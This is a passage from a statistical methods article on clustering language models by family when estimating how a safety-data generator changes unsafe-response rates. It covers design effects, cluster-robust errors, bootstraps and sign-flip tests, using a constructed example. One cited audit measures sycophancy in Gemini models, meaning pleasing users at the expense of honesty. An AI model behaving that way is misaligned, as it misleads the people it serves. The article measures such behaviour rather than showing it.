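where n is the number of models and the sum covers every ordered pair, including each model with itself. If all pairs of different models correlated at 0.53, with no family effect at all, the result would be 17²/(17 + 272 × 0.53²) = 3.1. Most of the drop from 17 to 2.86 therefore comes from similarity among all the models, much of it probably because some questions are hard for all of them. The figure does not mean that the eight families are worth only three.

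### Evidence against a simple family rule

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, did not detect more similar errors between models of the same family than between other models. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and averaged each model's error on each question over about 350 answers. These average errors were strongly correlated between models, at 0.60 to 0.69 even after they removed a shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. However, the 15 models came from about nine lineages, so few pairs shared a family, and the study could easily have missed an effect as small as Bugaud's.

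Zhang and colleagues found large differences between models of the same family. They had one model reply to a forum post and a second model reply to the first. They then counted how often the second hedged, meaning it softened a claim with a phrase from a fixed list. The main experiment used four fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B: Meta's own, two versions of Tülu 3, and DeepSeek's distilled model. The distilled model hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself and 16% of its replies to a Tülu model. This 18-percentage-point difference was larger than any hedging gap between families in a comparison of four similar-sized models.

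That result depends heavily on one unusual model. The other three Llama versions changed their hedging rates by only 6 to 8 points depending on the partner. The phrase list also agreed less well with a model judge on the Llama replies (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.38) than in the four-family comparison (0.70). Even so, the four versions hedged in 20% to 40% of their replies to Meta's model, so a shared base does not guarantee similar behaviour after different post-training. If the fifteen models in the constructed study had been post-trained before they received A's or B's data, the researchers should record each model's post-training recipe and try grouping the models by recipe as an alternative.

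### Correlated errors and correlated responses

All of this evidence concerns how models behave, whereas the contrast depends on how their behaviour changes when B's data replace A's. In a hypothetical example, two families of three base models have these unsafe rates:

| | After A's data | After B's data | B minus A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 30%, 31%, 29% | 25%, 31%, 34% | −5, 0, +5 |
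| Family 2 | 10%, 20%, 40% | 6%, 16%, 36% | −4, −4, −4 |

The models in Family 1 are almost equally unsafe after A's data, but the change affects them in unrelated ways. The change affects all three models in Family 2 identically, even though they differ widely in safety after A's data. If it affects other families differently, these three models provide little more information about the contrast than one of them would.

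The same is true of the simulation with ten million individuals. The regression errors and the treatment each had a within-cluster correlation of 0.001, but clustering made the standard error many times larger because the treatment's effect differed between clusters. High correlations between models' errors are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for clustering to matter.

The distinction also explains why models of different families can count as independent even though all large language models learn from much of the same web text. A response to B's data that all families share is part of δ, the effect that the researchers want to estimate. It is therefore no reason to put every model in one family, which would leave no basis for an interval. Similarity between families is a problem only when some families share a response that others lack, for example because two developers trained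 on output from the same teacher model.

There is little direct evidence on whether models of one family respond similarly to a generator. In the comparison by Miranda and colleagues, the OLMo generator ranked much higher with an OLMo student, which suggests a family effect. But the comparison had only one base model per family, so the result could equally be peculiar to that student. The Canadian follow-up study is evidence against a family effect, since Llama-1B and Llama-8B responded differently to fine-tuning.

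The evidence does not settle whether models in the same family respond alike. For a general claim, clustering by family is the safer default. If family doesn't matter, clustering will probably make the interval wider than necessary, but ignoring a real family effect makes the interval too narrow, and the claim may not hold for the next family. The researchers can also use the 15 differences to estimate how alike the members of a family are, though five families allow only a rough estimate.

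### Choosing a cluster and checking the choice

The choice of cluster follows from the sentence that the researchers want to publish. For a crossed design like the constructed study, the options are:

| Claim about B's data compared with A's | Independent unit among models | Check |
|---|---|---|
| They make these 15 base models safer | Training run | Leave out one base model at a time |
| They make models of these five families safer, including untested ones | Base model, with the families held fixed | Report each family separately |
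| They make base models in general safer | Model family | Regroup the models, then leave out one family at a time |

If the claim also extends to new prompts, the analysis needs to group results by prompt as well, or by prompt family where several prompts share a template. If all the models in each model family received data from only one generator, the model family is the unit for all three claims.

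Overly broad clusters can make intervals much wider than the estimand requires, which is why Abadie and colleagues criticise the common advice in econometrics to choose the largest possible clusters to be safe. In the constructed study, grouping families by the developer's country would leave two or three clusters, with no clear reason to expect a shared response within each.

The general claim is worth testing under at least two other groupings, one that separates successive versions with new pretraining and one that groups models by post-training recipe or teacher. Any model descended from two families should also be assigned to each in turn. Leaving out one family at a time then shows whether the result depends on a single family.

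Studies that cluster prompts already make such checks. *SameFact* (2026) describes an analysis that resampled matched pairs of prompts, then 43 template families, then 51 narrower groups, and then left out each template family in turn. The main ordering of the results was stable throughout. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling 200 groups of related comparisons instead of 1,200 individual ones widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but never changed the usual ranking of the models.

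When there are few groups, any single interval may not be fully reliable. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) had only three or four groups of sentence templates, so it reported intervals that resampled the templates alongside intervals that resampled only the items. The constructed study, with five model families, could likewise report the family-clustered interval as its main result and the interval based on 15 base models next to it. If B's advantage disappears when one distilled model moves from the Llama group to the DeepSeek group, the general claim is too fragile to publish without disclosing this.

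## How clustering by family changes the width of an interval

In the constructed study, the 15 seed-averaged differences (B minus A), in percentage points, are:

| Family | B minus A for its three base models | Family mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, −5, −7 | −6 |
| 2 | −4, −3, −5 | −4 |
| 3 | −1, 0, −2 | −1 |
| 4 | +1, +2, 0 | +1 |
| 5 | −5, −4, −6 | −5 |

The first model in Family 3 is the one discussed earlier. B's data lowered the unsafe rate in 11 of the 15 models, and the average difference is −3.0 points.

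The differences for the 15 models have a variance of 8. If the researchers treat the models as independent, the standard error is √(8/15) = 0.73. The t multiplier for 14 degrees of freedom is 2.14, so the 95% interval runs from −4.6 to −1.4. If they instead treat the five families as independent, they use the five family means, which have a variance of 8.5. The standard error is √(8.5/5) = 1.30 and the multiplier for 4 degrees of freedom is 2.78, so the interval runs from −6.6 to +0.6. The estimate is −3.0 in both cases, but only the second interval includes zero.

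### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

In every family of the constructed study, the three differences have a variance of 1, so the within-family variance is 1. The variance of the family means is 8.5, but variation within families contributes 1/3 to this because each mean covers only three models. Subtracting that leaves a between-family variance of 8.17, so ρ = 8.17 / (8.17 + 1) = 0.89, which means that two models from the same family respond almost identically to the change of data.

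The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a mean. Suppose there are k clusters of m observations each, and every observation has variance σ². In the variance of the total, each observation contributes its own σ² and a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others in its cluster. Dividing by the square of the number of observations gives

variance of the mean = σ²/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

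The term in square brackets is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, credits the idea to Kish's work on survey sampling. Economists call a closely related quantity the Moulton factor (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*).

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective number of independent observations. For 15 models in five families of three:

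| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 0.89 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |

Adding more models from the same families soon stops narrowing the interval much. As the number of models per family grows, the effective number of models approaches k/ρ, the number of families divided by the correlation within a family. In the constructed study this limit is 5.6, and the effective number is already 5.4 with three models per family.

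The formula is most useful for planning, because it assumes clusters of equal size and the same correlation between every pair of members. It can also mislead when applied to a standard error that has already been calculated. In the constructed study, the formula gives an increase by a factor of 1.67, the square root of 2.8, but the standard error rose by a factor of 1.79, from 0.73 to 1.30. The factors differ because the ordinary variance of 8 is too low. Models in the same family give similar differences, so 15 clustered differences spread out less than 15 independent ones would. The total variance estimated from its two components is 9.17, and 9.17/15 × 2.78 gives the correct squared standard error of 1.70.

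### Why the interval becomes 2.3 times as wide

Clustering by family increases the half-width of the interval from 1.6 to 3.6 points, a factor of 2.3. The increase comes from a standard error that is 1.8 times as large and a t multiplier that is 1.3 times as large (2.78 instead of 2.14).

The multiplier rises because the researchers estimate the spread from five family means instead of 15 differences. The design effect does not account for this, so an analyst who corrects the standard error but keeps the multiplier for 15 models gets an interval from −5.8 to −0.2. That interval excludes zero only because the analyst has assumed that the study contains more information about the spread between families than it does. With 50 families of three models, the multipliers based on families and on models would be almost equal (2.01 and 1.98), and nearly all of the widening would come from the standard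 error.

### The cluster-robust variance, step by step

Taking family means works well when all families have the same number of models. The cluster-robust variance gives the same answer in that case and also covers unequal families and regressions. For a simple average, the steps are:

1. Subtract the overall mean from every observation to get its residual.
2. Add up the residuals within each cluster.
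3. Square each cluster's sum, and add the squares.
4. Divide by N², where N is the total number of observations.
5. Multiply by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters.

In the constructed study, the residuals in Family 1 are −3, −2 and −4, which add up to −9. The sums for the other families are −3, +6, +12 and −6. The squares of these five sums add up to 306. Multiplying 306/225 by 5/4 gives 1.70, and the square root of that is 1.30, as before.

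The ordinary variance squares each residual before adding them, which gives 112 instead of 306. The difference of 194 is the sum of products of two different residuals from the same family. These products are mostly positive because models in a family tend to fall on the same side of the mean.

In a regression, each cluster's sum becomes a vector, s_g, in which every residual is multiplied by the explanatory variables for that observation. The most common version of the formula given by MacKinnon and colleagues is

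variance = G(N − 1) / [(G − 1)(N − k)] × (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ s_g s_gᵀ) (XᵀX)⁻¹

where X is the matrix of explanatory variables and k is now the number of coefficients. With a constant as the only variable, this reduces to the five steps. MacKinnon and colleagues also describe two versions that adjust the residuals. For an average over equal clusters, all three give the same result.

The method allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster but assumes that different clusters are uncorrelated. If two of the families share a teacher model and respond alike, the standard error of 1.30 is too small as well.

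Clustering can also make the standard error smaller. Suppose the same 15 differences had come from five families with the values (−7, −4, +2), (−6, −4, +1), (−6, −3, 0), (−5, −5, 0) and (−5, −2, −1). The residuals then almost cancel within each family, the intraclass correlation is −0.49, and the clustered standard error falls to 0.11. This would more likely be a coincidence than evidence of great precision, since there is no obvious reason for models in the same family to respond in opposite ways.

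Unequal family sizes raise another problem, because the average over models then differs from the average over families. If Family 1 had nine models with a mean of −6 and the other families still had three each, the average over models would be −3.9, while the average over families would stay at −3.0. The researchers have to decide which average they want to estimate before they calculate its standard error.

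### The cluster bootstrap, step by step

The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling, so it also works for medians, ratios and other statistics without a simple variance formula. For the constructed study, the steps are:

1. Draw five families at random with replacement.
2. Keep all three base models of every family drawn, and count them twice if the family appears twice.
3. Average the differences over the 15 models in the draw.
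4. Repeat this, for example 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the limits of the interval.

Researchers comparing several pairs of generators should use the same draws of families for every pair. Xu and colleagues did this with scenario families in their rental-scam benchmark, which kept the models and the matched variants aligned in every draw. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) describes the same approach with 15 tasks, each attempted five times. Its intervals clustered by task were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated the attempts as independent.

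A variant called the hierarchical bootstrap first draws clusters and then observations within each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as more conservative. Zhang and colleagues used it for conversations between models, drawing first from five pairings of models and then from the conversations within each. Their intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as those from resampling conversations independently. In the constructed study, the second stage would raise the bootstrap standard error only from 1.17 to 1.19. The second stage is also unnecessary there, because the family means already vary partly because of which three models the researchers picked.

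Resampling five families with replacement gives only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, few enough to calculate the bootstrap percentiles exactly. The resulting interval runs from −5.2 to −0.6 and, unlike the t interval, excludes zero. However, the bootstrap standard error of 1.17 is too small because its variance omits the factor of 5/4, and the percentiles don't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five families. This interval is therefore not enough to conclude that B's data are safer.

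### When the five families are all that matter

So far, clustering has widened the interval because the five families represented a larger population of families. If these five are the only families of interest, each becomes a stratum, a group that the study includes by design, and the differences between families add no uncertainty to the average.

Only the variation within families remains. Its variance is 1, so the standard error is √(1/15) = 0.26. Each family contributes two degrees of freedom to the estimate of that variance, ten in total, so the t multiplier is 2.23. The 95% interval runs from −3.6 to −2.4, about a third as wide as the interval that ignores family.

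Knowing the families can therefore make the interval either wider or narrower than the ordinary one, depending on the claim:

| What the researchers want to know | What a repeat would draw afresh | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect on a population from which they drew 15 base models one by one | Base models, regardless of family | −4.6 to −1.4 |
| The average effect on base models in general, including other families | Families, and base models within them | −6.6 to +0.6 |
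| The average effect on base models from these five families | Base models within the same families | −3.6 to −2.4 |

The interval in the top row doesn't match how the researchers chose the models. Because the intraclass correlation is 0.89, the interval is too narrow for a claim about new families and wider than necessary for a claim about these five families.

The narrow interval in the bottom row supports the conclusion that B's data lower the unsafe rate on average over these five families, but not that they lower it in every family. Family 4 has a mean of +1, with an interval of −0.3 to +2.3 if the researchers pool the within-family variance. For a developer who works only with Family 4, that result is more relevant than the average.

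The wide interval is also for an average, taken over all families of the kind sampled, so the result for one new family could fall well outside it. If family effects are roughly normal, a 95% prediction interval for the mean of three models from a sixth family runs from about −12 to +6.

### What more seeds, models or families would add

The variance of the average difference is the sum of a family, a model and a seed term:

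variance = F/5 + M/15 + S/45

As before, F is the variance between families and M the variance between base models within a family. S, the variance between pairs of training runs, now includes chance in the models' answers. The base model examined earlier had a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds on each data set. If it is typical, S = 1 + 1 = 2. Averaging three seeds reduces this to 0.67, which leaves 0.33 of the within-family variance of 1 for M. With F = 8.17,

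variance = 1.633 + 0.022 + 0.044 = 1.70

The family term makes up 96% of the total. Treating the families as fixed removes it and gives the standard error of 0.26. Treating the 15 base models as fixed too leaves only the seed term, with a standard error of 0.21.

The same sum predicts the effect of a larger study, provided that the variances stay the same:

| Design, with three seeds unless stated | Fine-tuned models | Standard error | Half-width of the 95% interval |
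|---|---|---|---|
| 5 families of 3 base models | 90 | 1.30 | 3.6 |
| The same with unlimited seeds | Unlimited | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| 5 families of 6 base models | 180 | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| 7 families of 3 base models | 126 | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| 7 families of 1 base model | 42 | 1.14 | 2.8 |
| 15 families of 1 base model | 90 | 0.78 | 1.7 |

Adding two families would shrink the interval's half-width from 3.6 to 2.7 points, while even unlimited seeds would barely change it. Seven families with one model each would give a narrower interval than the present study and need fewer than half as many training runs. Adding families narrows the interval because it reduces both the standard error and the t multiplier.

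With only one model per family, however, the researchers couldn't separate F from M, so they couldn't tell whether the effect varies between families or only between individual models. They also might not find 15 families that they can fine-tune. A reasonable compromise is to include as many families as possible and test two or three models in some of them.

The sum has no term for prompts because all 15 models answered the same 400 prompts. If those prompts happen to favour B, they shift all the differences in the same direction, and the spread between families does not reflect that shift. All three intervals therefore apply only to this set of prompts. To make a claim about new prompts, the researchers would have to resample prompts as well as families, as in the Multi-Bootstrap.

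### Scores and differences have different design effects

A design effect belongs to a particular quantity, so one measured on unsafe rates cannot be used for the difference between two generators. To see why, write the unsafe rates of base model m in family k as

rate after A's data = α + u_k + v_km

rate after B's data = α + δ + u_k + f_k + v_km + g_km

Here u_k is the family's general level of safety and v_km is the model's departure from it. As before, δ is the average effect of B's data, and f_k and g_km are the departures from it by family and by model. Subtracting cancels u_k and v_km and leaves δ + f_k + g_km. The intraclass correlation of the rates depends on how much u varies compared with v, and the intraclass correlation of the differences depends on how much f varies compared with g.

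If general safety has a standard deviation of 7 points between families and 4 points between models within a family, the rates after A's data have an intraclass correlation of 49/65 = 0.75 and a design effect of 2.5. If every family responds to B's data in the same way, f is zero and the differences have a design effect of 1. If families respond differently, as in the constructed study, the differences can have a larger design effect than the rates.

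The published measurements below all use clusters other than model families, so they show how large clustering effects can be but not how similar models in the same family are.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured the effect of clustering on both levels and differences. They studied agents that write their conclusions into a store of notes and later retrieve them, so a false note can lead to more. Each seed determines the topic and the planted falsehood, and each of five models runs on every seed. With nine seeds, the final share of false notes had an intraclass correlation of 0.69 within a seed. The design effect was 3.75, so the 45 runs carried as much information as 12 independent ones. Clustering by seed raised the standard error of the average share from 0.056 to 0.105.

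Chen and colleagues also compared different schedules for adding verified notes, using the same seeds for each schedule. With 44 seeds, the design effect was 3.56 to 3.66 for average levels but only 1.14 to 1.47 for these paired contrasts. Ignoring the clusters would make standard errors about 47% too small for levels, but only 6% to 18% too small for contrasts. The contrasts are less affected because a topic that makes contamination likely under every schedule raises both sides of the comparison, so its effect mostly cancels.

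Their results also show how unreliable these estimates are with few clusters. Differences between seeds accounted for 2% of the variance in the first three seeds, but 69% with nine. An analyst who stopped at three would have concluded that clustering hardly mattered. For the contrasts, clustering lowered the standard error from 0.037 to 0.034 with nine seeds, whereas the design effects with 44 seeds were all above 1.

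The same distinction matters in a mixed model, a regression with random terms for groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. With a random intercept for each subject, meaning a level of difficulty shared by all six models, the standard error of a difference between models was 0.0157, close to the unpaired value. Adding an intercept for each question lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a paired analysis. The subject intercept did little to lower the standard error because it affects both models in a comparison equally.

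An analogous mistake in the constructed study would make the interval too narrow. A mixed model of the 30 unsafe rates with intercepts only for family and base model allows some families to be safer in general, but assumes that B's data affect every family equally. The standard error of the difference is then 0.73, the same as if the researchers had ignored family. They need to add a random effect of the generator within each family, the f_k in the equations above.

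### How clustering changed verdicts on MMLU-Pro

Differences can have large design effects too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares adjacent models among the top ten on a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard. It calls a gap resolved if the 12,032 questions are enough to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Treating questions as independent leaves four of the nine gaps unresolved, and clustering them by the benchmark's 14 subjects leaves six.

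| Models compared | Gap in accuracy | Intraclass correlation of the differences | Design effect | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th and 5th | 6.61 points | 0.036 | 31.5 | 432 | 13,621 |
| 5th and 6th | 1.88 points | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 5,786 | 39,009 |

These correlations are far smaller than 0.89, but there are about 859 questions per subject, so (m − 1)ρ is still large. MacKinnon and colleagues also warn that small correlations can matter when clusters are large. The design effect was much smaller for most pairs, with a median of 1.9. It was large for the fourth and fifth models because their gap came mainly from particular subjects.

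"Resolved" is a stricter standard than "statistically significant". Calculated from Kotawala's figures, the gap between the fourth and fifth models is still about 2.6 clustered standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level. The gap between the fifth and sixth falls from 4.0 standard errors to 1.6 with clustering, so it also stops being significant.

The count also depends on the choice of clusters. It was four with random groups, five with each subject split in half, and nine with four groups based on difficulty. The difficulty groups are hard to justify as clusters because they cover the benchmark's whole range of difficulty and do not represent other groups outside it. The same objection can apply to the subjects. If the claim is only about performance on these 14 subjects, they are strata, and the larger standard errors do not apply. Clustering by subject is appropriate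 if the leaderboard is meant to show which model is better across subjects in general.

### The size of the effect in a sycophancy audit

A safety study with many responses per prompt can also have a large design effect. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The versions answered 350 prompts under three sets of instructions, and a judge model scored 8,830 responses from 1 to 5.

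Keough's main analysis treated the responses as independent, but he also reports the effect of clustering by prompt. With about 25 responses per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.171, the design effect is 5.15. The 8,830 responses are therefore equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and Keough warns that his published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

That factor applies most directly to averages, such as the overall sycophancy score of 1.60. It probably overstates the problem for comparisons between versions, because all the versions answered the same prompts and much of the variation between prompts cancels. In a paired test across the 350 prompts, Keough found clear differences between the three generations of Gemini. But all eight versions are Gemini models, so even a correctly clustered interval from this audit would apply only to Gemini.

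## Intervals when there are only a few families

A study of a single model family, such as the Gemini audit, provides no estimate of how much results vary between families. The constructed study has five families, which allow only a rough estimate. The five family means (−6, −4, −1, +1 and −5) have a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If family effects are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 1.7 to 8.4 points. Many common methods for calculating an interval for the average effect do not allow for that uncertainty, as they need to.

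### Why clustered intervals are too narrow

The usual theory behind cluster-robust standard errors assumes that the number of clusters, G, grows without limit, so that errors in estimating the variance average out. With few clusters, two problems remain even if all clusters are the same size.

An interval based on only five families can be too narrow for two reasons. First, the residuals are too small because researchers measure each family's distance from the average of the same five families, which lies closer to them than the true average does. The factor G/(G − 1) in the usual formula, where G is the number of families, corrects this on average. Second, the corrected variance is still a noisy estimate. With five families, it falls below the true variance 59% of the time, which makes the interval too narrow. Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom allows for this noise,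 but the normal critical value of 1.96 does not.

In the ideal case of normal family effects and equal families, the false-positive rate of a test that uses 1.96 follows directly from the t distribution:

| Families | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 8.2% |
| 20 | 6.5% |
| 50 | 5.6% |

With five families, a "95%" interval of this kind therefore contains the true average only 88% of the time.

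Simulations in econometrics have found error rates of the same size. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) warn in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* that standard tests can reject a true null hypothesis too often when there are 5 to 30 clusters. In their simulations, a bootstrap that recalculates the t-statistic in every draw could reduce rejection rates from 10% to the intended 5%. *GYROval* applies this advice to language models and estimates an error rate of 8% to 12% for panels of 11 to 20 models.

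Using the t distribution does not always bring the false positive rate down to its intended level. MacKinnon and colleagues took survey data on US teenagers, added a randomly generated variable that could have no real effect, and counted how often a 5% test found an effect. Ignoring clusters gave false positives in 22% to 62% of 10,000 simulations, depending on the outcome and the kind of variable. Clustering by nine regions, with the ordinary clustered standard error and the t distribution, still gave false positives in 7.2% to 9.1%.

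Clustering by 51 states (including Washington, D.C.) was no better, at 6.5% to 10.0%, because the states differ greatly in size. The 51 states were equivalent to only 13 to 16 equal clusters, and the nine regions to about seven, on a measure that adjusts for this imbalance. MacKinnon and colleagues therefore reject any fixed minimum number of clusters. They report that the ordinary method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases but unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones.

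### The same five means under four methods

The choice of method decides whether the constructed study appears to have found an effect:

| Method | 95% interval for B minus A, in points | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal critical value | −5.6 to −0.4 | 0.02 |
| Percentile bootstrap | −5.2 to −0.6 | 0.01 |
| t with 4 degrees of freedom | −6.6 to +0.6 | 0.08 |
| Exact sign-flip test | None at this level | 0.19 |

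The first three methods use the same estimate of −3.0. The normal and t intervals also use the same standard error of 1.30 and differ only in the multiplier, which is 1.96 for the normal interval and 2.78 for the t interval.

The bootstrap goes wrong before the question of a multiplier arises, because its standard error, as noted earlier, is only 1.17.

The limits of the interval come from counting all 3,125 possible ways to draw five families with replacement. The lowest possible average, −6, occurs in one set, where all five draws are Family 1. The average is −5.2 or lower in 96 sets and −0.6 or higher in 86. Since 2.5% of 3,125 is about 78, these two values are the limits of the interval. The average is zero or more in 21 sets, or 0.7%, and doubling that share gives the p-value of 0.01.

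Drawing more resamples would not help, because the list of 3,125 already includes every possible one. The bootstrap cannot draw a family that the study did not include. Family 4 is the only family with a positive mean, and a resample must include it at least three times to have an average above zero.

The t interval is the best default of the four, but its coverage is exact only if family effects are normally distributed, and five values are too few to confirm that. If one family in ten reacted much more strongly than the rest, a random sample of five would miss all such families 59% of the time. The five means would then contain no outlier, and the interval would be too narrow.

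### The sign-flip test and its floor

The sign-flip test does not assume normality. Its null hypothesis is that each family's effect is as likely to be +x as −x, for any size x. If that is true, every other combination of signs was as likely as the one observed.

With five families there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. The effects have sizes 6, 4, 1, 1 and 5, and the observed average is −3.0. The average is −3.4 if every effect is negative, and −3.0 if only one of the two effects of size 1 is positive. That second case covers two combinations, one of which is the observed data. Reversing all the signs in these three combinations gives three more, with averages of +3.4, +3.0 and +3.0. The other 26 combinations have averages closer to zero, so six of the 32 are at least as extreme as the data, and p = 6/32 = 0.19.

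The p-value has a floor. Reversing every sign leaves the size of the average unchanged, so at least two combinations are always as extreme as the observed one. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

2 / 2^G = 2^(1 − G).

With five families, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 5% level, even if B's data halve the unsafe rate in every family. With six families, the smallest possible value is 0.031 and the next is 0.0625, so a result is significant only if all six families favour the same generator. Adding a sixth family could not make the constructed study's result significant, because Family 4 already favours the other generator. Significance at the 1% level requires at least eight families.

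A confidence interval contains every value of the average effect that the test does not reject. Since this test cannot reject at 5% with five families, its 95% interval covers all values. Its 93.75% interval for the centre of the families' distribution runs from the lowest family mean to the highest, −6 to +1, because five independent families all fall on the same side of that centre with probability 2/32. Like the t interval, it includes zero.

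The test still requires independent families and, under the null hypothesis, symmetric effects. It would be misleading if B's data helped most families slightly and harmed a few badly. *ReplayLens* (2026), which audits how AI agents use the outcomes of past actions, describes the null hypothesis of its own test as cluster-level symmetry. That study has 48 clusters, so the floor makes no practical difference.

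### The wild cluster bootstrap

Flipping signs works for a simple average, but researchers often need a regression, for example to adjust for model size. The wild cluster bootstrap extends the idea to regressions. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend it for almost every clustered regression, in the version that imposes the null hypothesis:

1. Fit the regression with the effect of interest fixed at zero, and keep the residuals.
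2. For each cluster, draw +1 or −1 at random and multiply all the residuals in that cluster by it.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted values from step 1 to create a new data set.
4. Fit the full regression to the new data and calculate its clustered t-statistic.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of t-statistics at least as large, in absolute value, as the original one.

The clusters keep their sizes and explanatory variables in every draw, whereas an ordinary cluster bootstrap may draw the largest cluster three times or not at all. All residuals in a cluster change sign together, which preserves the correlation within the cluster. The method assumes independent clusters, and it works best when the clusters are similar and not too few. In the simulations with a meaningless variable, it gave false positives 4.9% to 6.8% of the time with the nine regions and 4.6% to 5.8% with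 the 51 states.

In the constructed study, the method gives the same p-value as the sign-flip test, 6/32. The regression has only a constant, so the residuals equal the differences when the effect is fixed at zero. There are again only 32 possible data sets, and because the families are equal in size, ranking the data sets by t-statistic gives the same order as ranking them by average.

Ties also matter when there are so few combinations. MacKinnon and colleagues' bootstrap formula counts only t-statistics strictly larger than the original. Excluding ties hardly matters with thousands of distinct values, but here it would reduce the p-value from 0.19 to 0.06. If all five families favoured B, the formula would give a p-value of zero unless ties were counted.

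Some researchers get around the limit of 2^G combinations by drawing the multipliers from six values instead of two, so that five families give 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. MacKinnon and colleagues report that this sometimes works much better when G is very small. It allows p-values below 0.0625, but the finer steps come from the choice of multipliers, not from more evidence about families.

Confidence intervals would be much less reliable without a crossed design. Suppose the researchers had given B's data to one family and A's data to the other four. The regression would then fit the B family's average exactly, that family's residuals would add up to zero, and the clustered standard error could easily be too small by a factor of five or more. The wild cluster bootstrap has the opposite problem, and may almost never reject when there is only one treated cluster. If two families had B's data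 and three had A's, the researchers could compare the result with the results under every other assignment of the data sets. But there are only ten ways to choose two families from five, so the p-value could never be below 0.1.

### Unequal families and corrected standard errors

In the earlier example of unequal families, Family 1 has nine of the 21 models, and the average over models is −3.9. A family this large pulls the average towards itself, which makes its own residuals too small. The ordinary clustered standard error is calculated from those residuals, so it is too small as well.

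The correction known as CR2, which MacKinnon and colleagues call CV2, enlarges the residuals to compensate. For a plain average, the steps are:

1. Add up the residuals in each family, as in the ordinary formula.
2. Divide each family's sum by √(1 − h), where h is the family's share of all the models. For Family 1, h = 9/21, so its sum grows by 32%. The other sums grow by 8%.
3. Square the results, add them, divide by the square of the number of models and take the square root.
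4. Replace G − 1 with degrees of freedom calculated for this particular average.

The last step uses Satterthwaite's approximation. The researchers choose a working model of how the observations vary and calculate the mean and variance that the estimated variance V would have under it. They then use

degrees of freedom = 2 × (mean of V)² / (variance of V).

For five equal families this gives exactly 4 degrees of freedom, and CR2 reproduces the ordinary t interval. With the large Family 1, the degrees of freedom depend on the working model. They are 3.0 if language models in the same family respond independently and 2.0 if they respond identically, which is closer to the constructed data. The second figure is lower because one family then largely determines V.

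A related correction, CR3, divides each sum by 1 − h instead of √(1 − h) and multiplies the final variance by (G − 1)/G. It is the same as a jackknife, which calculates the variance from how much the estimate changes when each cluster is left out in turn.

| Method, with nine models in Family 1 | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clustered | 1.38 | 4 | −7.7 to −0.03 |
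| CR3 | 1.67 | 4 | −8.5 to +0.8 |
| CR2, independent models | 1.50 | 3.0 | −8.6 to +0.9 |
| CR2, identical models | 1.50 | 2.0 | −10.3 to +2.6 |

Only the ordinary method gives an interval that excludes zero. An analyst could get that result just by testing six more models from a family whose results already favoured B.

MacKinnon and colleagues generally prefer CR3 with G − 1 degrees of freedom. In the simulations with nine regions, it gave false positives 4.5% to 5.5% of the time. They suggest CR2 with Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom mainly as a check, because they have seen no evidence that it performs better across a range of models. No correction is reliable under extreme imbalance. In one simulation where a single cluster held half of the sample, the ordinary method's false-positive rate approached 50% with 201 clusters. Real data can be this imbalanced. For example, about half of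 US corporations are incorporated in Delaware. Safety studies run the same risk if most of their models descend from one popular open-weight family.

If the researchers want an average that weights every family equally, they can avoid much of this by analysing the family means. Family 1's mean is slightly more precise than the others, but that hardly matters when nearly all the variation is between families.

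### Hierarchical Bayesian intervals

A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the family effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the effects. For the constructed study, the model could be

family mean = δ + f_k + noise, with f_k ~ Normal(0, τ²)

where δ is the average effect and τ is the standard deviation between families (the square root of F in the earlier formulas). The noise has a variance of 1/3, as before. The researchers also supply a prior, a distribution that expresses what they consider plausible before they see the data. The result is a 95% credible interval, which contains δ with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right.

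The model improves each family's estimate by partial pooling, which moves the family's mean towards the overall average. The weight on the family's own mean is τ²/(τ² + 1/3). At the estimated τ² of 8.17, the weight is 0.96, and Family 4 moves from +1 to +0.8. A family with noisier data would move further.

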